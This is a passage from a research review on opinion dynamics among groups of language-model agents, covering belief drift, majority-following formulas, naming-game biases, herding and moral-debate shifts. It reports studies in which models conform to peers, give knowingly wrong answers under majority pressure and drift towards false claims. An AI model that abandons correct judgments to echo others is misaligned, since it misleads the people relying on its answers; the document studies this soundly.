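A group can also drift when its members have no view of the topic. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, invented a town that had to choose between expanding its railway and keeping its roads, so that no model would bring an opinion from training. They stored each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. The model turned the number into a comment of one or two sentences, and a second copy of the model read the comment and estimated how strongly it supported rail. A fixed formula then moved each listener's belief towards that estimate. Because the formula could only average, any shift in the group's mean beyond the small effect of who spoke when had to come from how the models wrote or read the comments.

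When all 20 agents were easy to persuade, they came to agree almost completely. Their mean belief started at 0.50 and ended at 0.50 with gpt-5.4, 0.44 with gpt-5.4-mini, 0.15 with claude-sonnet-4-6 and 0.01 with Llama-4-Scout. Yet the models conveyed individual beliefs quite well. For every model, the correlation between a speaker's belief and the belief listeners inferred from the speaker's comment was between 0.94 and 0.97.

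The outcome depended on the direction of the errors. The two GPT models exaggerated both sides, so their errors largely canceled out. Claude exaggerated only support for roads, so a belief of 0.35 was read as 0.24, and every Llama comment came across as more favorable to roads than the speaker was. If everyone in a group starts at 0.50, reads each message as 0.02 lower than the writer meant, and adopts what they read, the group reaches 0.10 after 20 rounds. If each agent instead keeps giving half the weight to its first opinion, the group settles at 0.48. Akbar and colleagues found the same contrast. In groups that included stubborn agents, all four models ended close to the opinions that the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts.

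The same thing could happen with a moral question. If a model regularly reads "Dana probably shouldn't lie" as "Dana must not lie", a chain of such readings could turn a mild reservation into a firm rule that no agent held at the start.

### Groups that adopt false claims

Dhayalkar's study shows what small shifts in confidence can lead to when the claim is false. It placed 12 real copies of a model in networks of different shapes for eight rounds, then simulated populations of 10,000. Running that many language models would have cost far too much, so each simulated agent followed a rule, fitted to the earlier exchanges, that calculated its new confidence from its old confidence and the number it saw.

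In the simulations, populations based on four of the eight models (three Qwen2.5 models and Gemma-3-4B) usually came to accept false claims, such as that people use only 10% of their brains. The real groups of 12 behaved similarly where they can be compared. Their average confidence in false claims ended at 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B, but at 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B. Size does not explain the difference, because the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rejected the claims that the 7-billion-parameter one accepted. The two smallest models raised their confidence in true and false claims by similar amounts, which suggests that they were agreeing with whatever they read.

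The shape of the network hardly affected the result. In the real groups, changing the shape moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. This is compatible with Yazici and colleagues' finding about speed, since a network can determine how soon a group agrees without determining what it agrees on. Wording mattered more than the network's shape. Simulated populations based on Qwen2.5-3B ended at an average confidence of 0.30 when peers sounded certain and 0.61 when peers gave the same numbers but expressed doubt.

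The group experiments used only four claims, two of them false, and the agents exchanged numbers without arguments. The models were also much smaller than those most people use in 2026, so the same failure may be rarer in current systems. But a drift on whether Dana should lie could be mistaken for a considered consensus, while an equally large drift towards a false claim about brains is easy to spot because the truth is known.

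### Scores, prompts and misreadings as explanations

The experimental methods may produce some of these effects. In the study by Yazici and colleagues, gpt-5-nano might score a balanced message about Bitcoin as hostile, which would make the group appear to drift when it had not. Such scoring errors can't explain the whole pattern, because studies that measured opinions in other ways also found drift. Brockers and colleagues, like Dhayalkar, read the probabilities that models gave to numerical answers, and Probine and colleagues compared the agents' posts with reference texts for and against each topic.

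Scores can also exaggerate the loss of diversity. Two messages against euthanasia get the same score even if one appeals to the sanctity of life and the other to the pressure that disabled patients might feel. A group could therefore agree on the verdict while its members still give different reasons for it.

The short prompts are a more serious problem. Yazici and colleagues assigned each starting opinion in a single prompt, which told the agent to impersonate, for example, someone who "absolutely hates" Bitcoin. Later prompts repeated whether the agent was stubborn or open-minded but not which side it was on, so an agent may have stopped playing its part. An agent can also fail to adopt the assigned opinion in the first place. When Brockers and colleagues told Llama to oppose vaccination strongly, it once wrote a defense of vaccines and rated them almost at the top of the scale.

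The best check is a control group whose agents never communicate. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, gave ten agents one-sentence personas and had them discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. They measured opinions with a six-item questionnaire. Half the items favored subsidies and half opposed them, so an agent that agreed with everything would score as neutral. In a control condition, the agents answered the questionnaire repeatedly but didn't write or read any messages. The table gives the final standard deviation of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1.

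| Model and personas | With discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| claude-opus-5, moderate | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| gpt-4.1, moderate | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| claude-opus-5, committed | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| gpt-5.6-sol, committed | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The groups with moderate personas started with a spread of 0.47. Copies of claude-opus-5 lost most of that spread whether or not they talked, so without the runs that had no discussion, their convergence would have been wrongly attributed to discussion. Copies of gpt-4.1 moved apart when left alone, and discussion prevented this. The committed personas included a climate scientist who considered subsidies a moral necessity. No agent with a committed persona changed sides without discussion, but discussion still brought the claude-opus-5 and gpt-5.6-sol groups much closer together. Weak personas can therefore explain some, but not all, of the convergence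 in such experiments.

A persona that wears off is a practical problem as well as a flaw in the method. Some developers might rely on personas to get varied opinions from one model, and they would lose that variety even if the agents never influenced each other.

Misreading is the hardest explanation to rule out. Akbar and colleagues could measure it because, unlike Yazici and colleagues, they knew what each agent believed before it wrote. The groups in Yazici and colleagues' study drifted against Bitcoin but in favor of veganism, so a general tendency to read messages as more negative than they are can't explain both results, though a model could still misread different topics in different directions.

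### Averaging compared with drift to a default

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, offers a simple way to tell averaging from drift: start several groups of the same model at different mean opinions and see whether they end in different places. If agents average with equal influence but also feel a constant pull towards a default opinion,

final mean = (1 − κ) × starting mean + κ × default

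When κ is 0, the group keeps its starting mean, so a plot of final means against starting means has a slope of 1. When κ is 1, every group ends at the default, so the slope is 0.

Yang ran this test with agents that exchanged numbers from 0 to 100. On remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food, groups of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek and Gemini ended, on average, within about 1.5 points of their starting mean. On the claim that the Earth is flat, the GPT and Claude groups fell to almost zero wherever they started, an average drop of 46 points. DeepSeek groups fell by 18 points, and Gemini groups did not move.

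These results conflict with the idea that groups always drift on debatable topics, possibly because these agents exchanged numbers, while those in Yazici and colleagues' study wrote prose. When Yang let groups of six write freely, the Claude and GPT groups converged, but the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups stayed split. Perhaps models treat the wrongness of slavery as settled, like the shape of the Earth, and Dana's dilemma as debatable, like remote work, but none of these studies tested that.

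Suppose two groups of copies of one model rate how acceptable it is for Dana to lie. The first group starts with a mean of 0.7 and the second with 0.3. If the agents within each group average their ratings with equal influence, each group loses its internal disagreement, but the groups end at 0.7 and 0.3. If the agents instead drift to a default of 0.4, both groups end there, so the difference between the groups disappears as well. The first group has also moved away from a view that most of its members may have held.

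Averaging and drift also call for different remedies. Keeping groups apart, or limiting how much agents read of each other, preserves diversity that averaging would destroy. The copies of claude-opus-5 converged without exchanging a message, however, so these measures do little against drift. Adding more copies doesn't help, because they share the same default. Using models with different defaults might help, since Mixtral and DolphinMixtral were far apart on abortion, but Brockers and colleagues never put two different models in the same conversation.

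## Majority-following in large populations of models

Agents that exchange numerical answers can each move part of the way towards the others, but on a yes-or-no question, an agent that sees 40 others on one side must either join them or not.

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested how language models choose between two opinions when they can see which one each other member of their group supports. Each group consisted of 50 copies of one model, and each copy started with one of the two opinions. In each round, the researchers picked a copy at random, showed it a list of the other 49 with their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. They repeated this over many rounds. The copies gave no reasons, had no memory of earlier rounds and did not see their own current opinion. The prompt didn't tell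 them to agree.

The researchers used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political or social, such as "right to die" and "preservation of life at all costs", but six were trivial, such as coffee and tea. The agents saw only these short labels, without arguments or a case to consider.

### Conformity and bias in one formula

De Marzo and colleagues describe a population by its balance, m, which is the share of agents supporting one opinion minus the share supporting the other. If everyone says that Dana should lie, m is 1. If the group is evenly split, m is 0, and if everyone says that Dana should tell the truth, m is −1. The researchers measured how often an agent chose a given opinion at different values of m. For almost all models and pairs, one formula fitted the answers well:

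P(m) = (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]) / 2

Here P(m) is the chance that the next agent says Dana should lie, and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. β measures conformity. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it sides with the majority more reliably. h is the model's own bias, which is positive if the model leans towards lying. This bias works like extra votes, so with h = 0.1 an agent responds to an even split as an unbiased agent would respond to a 55–45 majority for lying.

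The table shows what the formula gives for β = 2 and two strengths of bias.

| Others who say Dana should lie | Chance that the next agent says so, h = 0.1 | Chance that the next agent says so, h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 30% | 23% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 70% | 88% | 94% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

An opinion tends to gain supporters when the chance that the next agent chooses it is higher than the share of the group that already holds it. With the weaker bias, lying gains supporters only if about 40% of the group already favor it. If 10% favor it, the next agent chooses it only 6% of the time, so support shrinks, even though the model leans towards lying when the group is evenly split. With the stronger bias, the next agent chooses lying 12% of the time when 10% favor it, and lying gains supporters from any starting point until nearly everyone favors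 it.

### How a group gets stuck on the side it disfavors

A large population settles where the next agent's expected answer matches the current balance:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

If we plot both sides of this equation against m, the left side is a straight line and the right side is an S-shaped curve. If they cross three times, the group can settle at either of the outer crossings, and the middle one is the tipping point between them. If they cross only once, the crossing is on the side the model is biased toward, and every group ends up there.

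The boundary between these cases is where the curve just touches the line, so that both have a slope of 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]), and since tanh[β(m + h)] equals m wherever they meet, this is β(1 − m²). Setting it equal to 1 gives m = −s on the disfavored side, where s = √(1 − 1/β). Substituting −s for m in the equation above gives the largest bias that still allows a group to get stuck:

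h_c = s − artanh(s)/β

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, s is 0.71 and artanh(s) is 0.88, so h_c is about 0.27. A population with h = 0.1 can therefore stay near m = −0.93, with only 3.5% of agents recommending the lie that the model leans towards, whereas one with h = 0.3 can't. Stronger conformity lets a group get stuck against a stronger bias, and at β = 3 the limit is 0.43. When β is 1 or less, the curve is never steep enough to cross the line three times, and the starting majority doesn't matter in the long run.

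Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others while an outside field pulls them all one way. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had already found that it describes language models choosing between two meaningless letters (*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, 2024). They randomly swapped the letters to cancel any preference for one of them, so their formula had no h. Swapping didn't cancel the preference for "yes" over "no", which was too strong. A population's bias about Dana might therefore depend on whether the question is "Should Dana lie?" or "Should Dana tell the truth?"

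### The same model with different opinions

Whether a group of agents can get stuck on its initial majority's position depends on both the topic and the model. With Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, evenly split groups choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards self-identification. When 70% of agents started on the side of biological sex classification, some runs ended nearly unanimous for it and others nearly unanimous against it. When 90% started there, almost every run stayed there. On "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", the same model always ended up favoring renewable energy, however large the initial majority for fossil fuels. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, always moved towards gender self-identification.

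De Marzo and colleagues used the fitted values of β and h to calculate how many of the 100 pairs fall in the region where a population can settle on either side. The share was over 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The share varied widely among the other six models, and the smaller ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had fewer such pairs.

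To check the boundary, the researchers chose 20 random pairs for each model and ran 10 simulations of each, starting with 95% of agents on the side the model disfavored. Groups mostly stayed there when the formula predicted that they could, and returned to the favored side otherwise. This is good evidence that the formula describes these groups, but the test was not very demanding. The agents had no memory and saw only the list, so their behavior depended only on the current balance between the two sides, and the researchers had already measured how they respond to that. The formula might not describe agents that remember, argue or have a reason to hold out.

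De Marzo and colleagues reworded the prompt's introduction in five ways, for instance by calling the list a survey or a group discussion. The curve stayed S-shaped every time, but β and h changed enough that some pairs could cross the boundary. The share of pairs on which a model can get stuck therefore depends partly on the prompt.

### Amplified majorities, divided groups and lock-in

These runs include clear cases of majority amplification, in which a 70% majority could grow to nearly 100%. They also show how copies of one model can end up further apart. If one population starts with 65% in favor of lying and another with 35%, and both have β = 2 and h = 0.1, the first ends at about 99% and the second at 3.5%, so a gap of 30 percentage points grows to 95. On Yang's plot of final against starting positions, these groups would give a step, whereas averaging gives a sloping line and drift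 a flat one. As with Salganik and colleagues' songs, variety falls within each group while the groups grow apart.

When h is beyond the boundary, all groups of the same model reach the same verdict. Groups of different models may do so too. De Marzo and colleagues compared the biases of their nine models and found that most pairs leaned the same way across topics, especially pairs from the same family. Mixing models would therefore protect a group less than one might hope, although the researchers tested only populations of identical agents.

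These agents never received new evidence or arguments, so their behavior doesn't show whether a stuck group is locked in. But the formula suggests how lock-in could happen. Suppose a population with β = 2 has settled on telling Dana to lie, and then every agent learns that the friend drives a school bus. Say this changes the model's bias from 0.1 in favor of lying to 0.2 against it. In an evenly split group, an agent would now recommend the lie only 31% of the time. But 0.2 is still below the limit of 0.27, so the majority's influence would outweigh the new fact. About 94% of the population would still recommend the lie, even though each agent had taken the fact into account.

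A population can also keep an opinion after whatever produced it is gone. De Marzo and colleagues temporarily added agents that never changed their opinion. After these agents were removed, some groups stayed on the side the agents had supported.

The researchers call such groups misaligned, meaning only that they settle on the opposite side from the one they would choose after an even start. By that standard, Gemma agents that settle on biological sex classification are misaligned because of how Gemma leans, regardless of which view is better. If a model's own bias were a mistake, a misaligned group could be right. The researchers also describe the agents as individually aligned, but h comes from answers given alongside a list of other agents' opinions, and a model's preference in that setting can differ from its preference when asked alone.

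### Groups that depart from their members' preferences

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) compared them directly in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They used the naming game, a standard way to study how conventions arise without anyone in charge. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if they pick the same word and lose 50 if they don't, so each agent has a reason to match its partner, unlike the agents in De Marzo and colleagues' study. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, including both players' choices, but doesn't know that it belongs to a population and never learns what most of the others prefer.

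The researchers used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model) and eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". To simulate large populations with less computation, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given every possible memory. Two words and up to five meetings allow only 1,365 possible memories, so the simulation could look up an agent's probabilities instead of running the model again. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, compared this shortcut with answers that Phi-4 generated. Four of 64 memories showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as expected by chance.

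An agent's choice before its first meeting shows its individual preference. In populations of 24, interaction changed that preference in three ways:

- It could amplify a preference. Llama and GPT agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" at the start, and their populations agreed on "Mexican" more often than the individual preference would suggest.
- It could create one. Agents that chose evenly between "White" and "African" formed populations that agreed more often on "African".
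- It could reverse one. Agents that initially preferred "straight" to "gay" formed populations that usually agreed on "gay".

A model can choose evenly between two words at first and still produce a biased group because its later choices depend on its memory. Suppose one agent says "White" and its partner says "African". Both lose points, and both now have a reason to switch. If the model switches to "African" slightly more often than it switches to "White", that difference recurs across meetings, even though nobody could detect it from the model's first choice. A large enough difference can also overcome an initial preference for the other word.

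Which option a population settles on depends on the model. When the options were "her" and "his", agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences, but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his". Flint and colleagues suggest that training data, later alignment training and the prompt may all contribute to such tendencies, but their experiment can't separate these causes.

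### Why chance matters less in larger groups

The same agents can give different results depending on group size. The table shows how often GPT populations that reached agreement chose "African" over "White".

| Agents in the population | Runs that agreed on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few chance early choices can fill everyone's memory with one word in a small group, but in a large group these chance differences mostly cancel out. As a simplified example, suppose each agent independently picks one word with a probability of 55%. The other word wins the first round 43% of the time among 3 agents, 16% of the time among 101 and less than 0.1% of the time among 1,001. In a large enough group, even a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories can therefore decide the outcome every time.

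This removes variety between groups. All the runs in the table end in agreement, so diversity within each population is zero whatever its size. Across many separate populations, however, the entropy of the chosen words is 0.97 bits for groups of three and 0.14 bits for groups of 100. A developer who replaced many small groups with a few large ones could lose this variety without changing the model.

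The group size at which the result becomes certain varies widely. Two agents were enough for Llama with "short" and "tall", but Qwen populations choosing between "Black" and "White" remained unpredictable up to about 10,000 agents. Group size can also determine the kind of distortion. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" occurred only in groups of six or more, so a test with five agents would have missed it. The simulations covered groups of up to a million, according to Quadir in a statement for City St George's, University of London. A few populations never agreed, notably large Llama groups choosing between "old" and "young" or "less" and "more".

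Flint and colleagues also derived what an infinitely large population would do. Their equations track the share of agents with each possible memory, and agreement on a word is stable if the population returns to it after a few agents deviate. In the 2025 version's calculations, agreement on either word is stable for GPT-4o and Phi-4 in all eleven pairs. Large groups still choose the same word each time because they start with empty memories, and from there the dynamics lead to only one of the two agreements. A large population that started with everyone using the other word could stay with it.

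The outcome for a larger group is easier to predict from a neutral start, but the group is harder to move once it has settled. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, a group stuck on the side it disfavors can escape only if enough agents happen to switch within a short time. The expected time to escape grows exponentially with group size. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, a group of 100 would stay stuck roughly 2,600 times as long as a group of 50.

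That calculation assumes β stays the same as groups grow, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the earlier study with meaningless letters, De Marzo and colleagues found that conformity weakened in larger groups for most models. They estimated that groups could easily reach unanimity only up to about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In the 2026 study, conformity stayed about the same or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents, while the models' own bias tended to weaken. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that larger groups are, if anything, slightly more likely to get stuck. But the two studies used different models and different kinds of opinions, so it isn't clear which finding would apply to a moral question.

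### When agents have something to judge

Neither main design gave agents much to reason about. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo says the experiment with letters had "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". The naming game adds memory and a reward, but the reward is for matching, so adopting a partner's word is a good strategy. Choosing "gay" over "straight" as a code word doesn't show whether a model would judge gay and straight people differently. Flint and colleagues also tested a version in which agents gave brief reasons for their choices. Groups still developed biases that grew with group size, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals still occur.

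Agents might rely less on the crowd when there is something to judge. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* by repeating Salganik and colleagues' music experiment with 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent had a persona with its own taste in music. The agent chose four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group chose independently, and 16 other groups saw how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents in the same group. Half of those 16 groups also saw the songs sorted by popularity.

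The lyrics did not prevent herding. In every model, agents who saw the counts made different recommendations from agents who chose alone, and popularity varied more between groups. When the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did, again in every model. The human crowds had partly corrected themselves, with later choices matching independent taste better than earlier ones in 15 of the 16 groups that saw download counts. The models' groups showed no consistent correction, and with sorted lists the average change was close to zero.

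Hashemi and colleagues compare their agents with people only loosely, because the people heard the songs, could sample as many as they liked, and downloaded songs rather than recommending them. The comparison between models is more reliable because every model did the same task. More capable models herded less. With sorted lists, a model's score on a general benchmark had a correlation of −0.85 with how far its groups departed from independent choices. GPT-5 departed about as far as the human groups, while Gemma 3 4B departed more than eight times as far.

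De Marzo and colleagues, by contrast, expect the problem to get worse as models improve. In their experiment with letters, groups of 50 GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus models reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku models never did. In their 2026 study, the larger of two models in the same family also tended to conform more, though the difference was pronounced in only one of the three families. Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. If a prompt contains only a list of opinions, a capable model can use nothing else, and a weak model may look independent because it answers erratically. If the prompt also contains lyrics, a capable model can judge those. If so, capable models should herd most when the prompt gives them little else to consider. None of the models in the 2026 study reasoned at length before answering, and in the music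 experiment, models designed to do so herded less on average.

Models can follow others even when the correct answer is clear. Dolan describes another experiment by De Marzo's group in which models compared the lengths of lines. They were always right when asked alone, but began to give wrong answers when told that other participants had chosen the wrong line.

### Majorities on moral questions

Like the songs, Dana's dilemma has details to weigh, but unlike the lines, it has no measurable right answer. The closest evidence comes from telling models what a majority prefers and checking whether their moral choices change. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models which of two groups of people to save from death. They then added a short cue favoring one group, such as a sentence saying that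 people in a recent survey preferred to save it. They also tried other cues, including examples and emotional appeals, and tested every cue in favor of each group.

On average, a cue changed how often a model chose a group by 15 percentage points. But 17.7% of the statistically significant effects backfired, meaning they went in the opposite direction to the one intended, and the survey sentence was among the cues that backfired most often. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, 75% of the significant effects across all cues backfired. If a model reliably answered against the majority it saw, its β would be negative. A population of such agents would not become unanimous, because each gain for one side would make the next agent more likely to choose the other.

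However, that may not apply to Dana. On a set of everyday dilemmas more like Dana's, only 0.2% of significant effects backfired. The cues in that set favored a value, such as honesty, instead of naming a choice. A model might also respond differently to the survey sentence, which reported what people preferred, than to the list of other AI agents that De Marzo and colleagues' agents saw. The models in the study did not see each other's answers, so it shows how a model reacts to a reported majority but not how a population would develop.

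Agents may also respond differently to the size of a majority when they argue. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had copies of a model argue about moral dilemmas. The more capable models resisted a majority but gave in when all three others disagreed with them. De Marzo and colleagues' formula depends only on the balance of opinion, so a lone ally has no special effect in it. In a discussion of Dana's case, one remaining defender of honesty might have far more influence than one vote in a list of 49.

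## Small groups of models discussing moral questions

Models that discuss a case can give each other reasons, so a group can reach a judgment that its members' initial votes would not predict. The clearest example comes from dilemmas in which someone must harm one person to save others.

### A shift towards sacrificing one person

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, compared how six models judged such dilemmas alone and in groups. Working alone, a model read a dilemma, wrote an argument and rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In groups, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a consensus and to adjust their ratings if the arguments warranted it. Each copy then wrote a private reflection and gave a final rating, which it was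 told the others would not see.

A high rating is utilitarian in that it means placing total welfare ahead of a rule against harming people. In the "personal" dilemmas the harm is direct, as when a doctor considers poisoning a patient who plans to infect others with a deadly disease. In the "impersonal" version, the doctor considers pressing an override that will automatically end the patient's life.

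Groups gave higher ratings than single models. Discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.36 overall (a shift of 0.31 on the logit, or log-odds, scale) and by 1.81 on personal dilemmas (a shift of 0.59). If 30% of solo ratings on personal dilemmas were 5 or higher, discussion would raise that share to 44%. Ratings on impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly. Pairs and groups of three shifted by similar amounts.

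The table compares each model's shift with its starting point, which is its solo position on personal dilemmas relative to GPT-4.1.

| Model | Solo position (logits) | Shift in groups (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0.57 (significant only in threes) |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.42 | 1.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.65 |
| QwQ | 2.13 | 0.69 |

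All six models moved in the same direction, but they didn't become more alike. Adding the two columns suggests that the gap between GPT-4.1 and QwQ was about as large after discussion (2.25) as before it (2.13), though the comparison is rough because the columns come from separate regressions. Discussion also moved the models away from the side they had leaned towards, so the shift is not majority amplification. Their average solo ratings on personal dilemmas ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, all below the midpoint of 4.

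In one transcript from the paper, two agents discussed a dilemma in which an enemy doctor tells a parent to hand over one of two children for a fatal experiment, or he will take both. The first agent initially rated handing over a child at 2 and the second at 3. Each then praised the other's reasoning, added a consideration in favor of handing over a child, and raised its rating. By the last round both gave it a 6, and in private they gave it 7 and 6. Neither agent developed a case for refusing. Averaging their initial ratings could not have produced this result, since both were 3 or below.

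Human groups show a similar shift, but discussion seems to affect people differently. In an earlier experiment with people, groups reached more utilitarian verdicts while their members' individual judgments stayed the same, according to the highlights reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021). People went along with a verdict they did not necessarily accept. The models could return to their own view in their private reflections, but the prompt for each reflection included the whole discussion, so a model wrote it after reading several pages of argument for one side.

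The causes of the shift may also differ between human and model groups. Psychologists use a set of dilemmas called the CNI questionnaire to separate sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and a preference for inaction. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a study by Rokosz and others in which only sensitivity to consequences explained the shift in human groups. The pooled results for models looked similar, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.045) and some models didn't fit the pattern. Llama groups, for example, also became more favorable to actions with worse overall outcomes, which greater attention to consequences can't explain. The explanation for GPT-4.1 is also unsettled, because the paper describes the model as readier to break a rule when the gain is large, while the team's conference poster describes it as more impartial.

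The poster also reports that pairs of models from different families shifted by −0.30, away from utilitarian judgments, while pairs of the same model shifted by +0.29. The researchers also told some agents to reason from duties and others to reason as utilitarians. Pairs with one agent of each kind moved away from utilitarianism, while pairs in which both reasoned from duties moved towards it. Keshmirian and colleagues recommend mixing moral frameworks to undo the utilitarian shift. However, the shift in mixed-family pairs was about as large as the one in same-model pairs, so a developer who mixes model families might get a different bias rather than none.

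To check whether longer reflection has the same effect as discussion, the researchers had a single model repeatedly criticize and revise its own reasoning. Papernotes' *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, a machine-written summary of the paper, states that this produced no significant shift. If that is correct, the other agents' messages matter, even when they come from copies of the same model.

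### Who gives way when models assign blame

Everyday conflicts are a better comparison to Dana lying to the manager, because no lives are at stake. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts on which human commenters disagreed most. A model could blame the poster, clear the poster, blame everyone, blame nobody or ask for more information.

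In the parallel version, two models answered separately, read each other's verdicts and explanations, and answered again, for up to four rounds. The instructions were to change a verdict if necessary, but not just to reach agreement.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed by the end | Share of dilemmas in which each model changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66% | 91% | Claude 28%, GPT 3% |
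| Claude and Gemini | 53% | 89% | Claude 34%, Gemini 33% |
| GPT and Gemini | 54% | 83% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41% |

GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict, so when the models came to agree, they usually agreed on its view. In its debates with Gemini, the two models moved from disagreement to agreement on 29% of dilemmas, but GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on only 0.6%. At least about 98% of those agreements were on GPT-4.1's first verdict. GPT-4.1 was also the most lenient of the three models, clearing the poster in 79% to 85% of its first verdicts, compared with 51% to 56% for the other two.

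GPT-4.1 behaved very differently when the models answered in turn. When Claude answered first, GPT-4.1 immediately agreed with it in nearly 90% of dilemmas. When GPT-4.1 answered first, Claude immediately agreed in about 40%, less often than when the two answered separately. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that each model that had already given a verdict in a round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving the same verdict by 9.2. The figure was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, or almost no effect, for Claude. So whether a model yields can depend on whether it has already given its own verdict. If GPT-4.1 and Claude discussed Dana's lie, the verdict could depend on which answered first.

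The models' reasons also became more alike. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. GPT-4.1 appealed more often to personal autonomy, boundaries and honest communication, while the other two models, Claude and Gemini, appealed more often to empathy and constructive dialogue. The overlap between a pair's values rose by 30% to 60% when the models first disagreed and later agreed, and by 6% to 17% when they never agreed. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's values of personal liberty after changing their verdicts. When GPT-4.1 changed its verdict, it most often adopted empathy.

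This might mean that the values persuaded the models, or that the models reached a verdict first and then cited values to support it. A model that has decided that the poster isn't at fault needs reasons, and personal boundaries are an obvious one. Because the labels were attached to finished explanations, they can't show which came first.

### Agreement on simpler rules

Discussion can also make a group's judgments more extreme. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave five models from different developers 1,000 dilemmas modeled on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The models first voted privately. If they disagreed, they read each other's votes and reasons and debated for up to five rounds. They were unanimous in 36% of dilemmas before debate and in 95% by the end.

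The researchers measured how strongly each feature of the people or animals at risk affected the choice. A score of 1 for species means always sparing humans over animals, 0 means species makes no difference, and a negative score means favoring animals. The average distance from the human participants' scores, across nine features, was 0.209 for the pooled first votes and 0.315 for the groups' decisions.

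| Feature | Range of the five models' scores before debate | Range after debate | Distance from humans, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 0.14 to 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.03 → 0.37 |
| Number of lives | 0.39 to 0.92 | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.06 → 0.26 |
| Age | −0.20 to 0.57 | 0.20 to 0.29 | 0.34 → 0.28 |
| Gender | −0.12 to 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.11 → 0.01 |

After debate, the models differed very little on any of the four features. On species, their pooled first votes were close to human preferences because some models gave species more weight than humans do and others gave it less. Debate removed this balance, and the models then almost always voted to save humans. Qwen, which was closest to human preferences at first, changed its vote most often and ended up about as far from them as the other models. On age and gender, where the models had initially leaned in opposite directions,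 the group moved closer to the human average.

Todorov and colleagues attribute the extreme results to debate, but majority rule alone could have produced much of the effect. If five models each spare humans 70% of the time and vote independently, the majority will spare humans 84% of the time without any discussion. The same calculation with the five models' actual species scores gives a majority score of about 0.93, close to the 0.95 to 1.00 seen after debate. The study compared group decisions with pooled individual votes, so it can't show how much debate contributed beyond majority voting. Five people who had to give one answer would also look more extreme than the same people polled separately. The researchers do not claim that the groups' decisions were morally worse.

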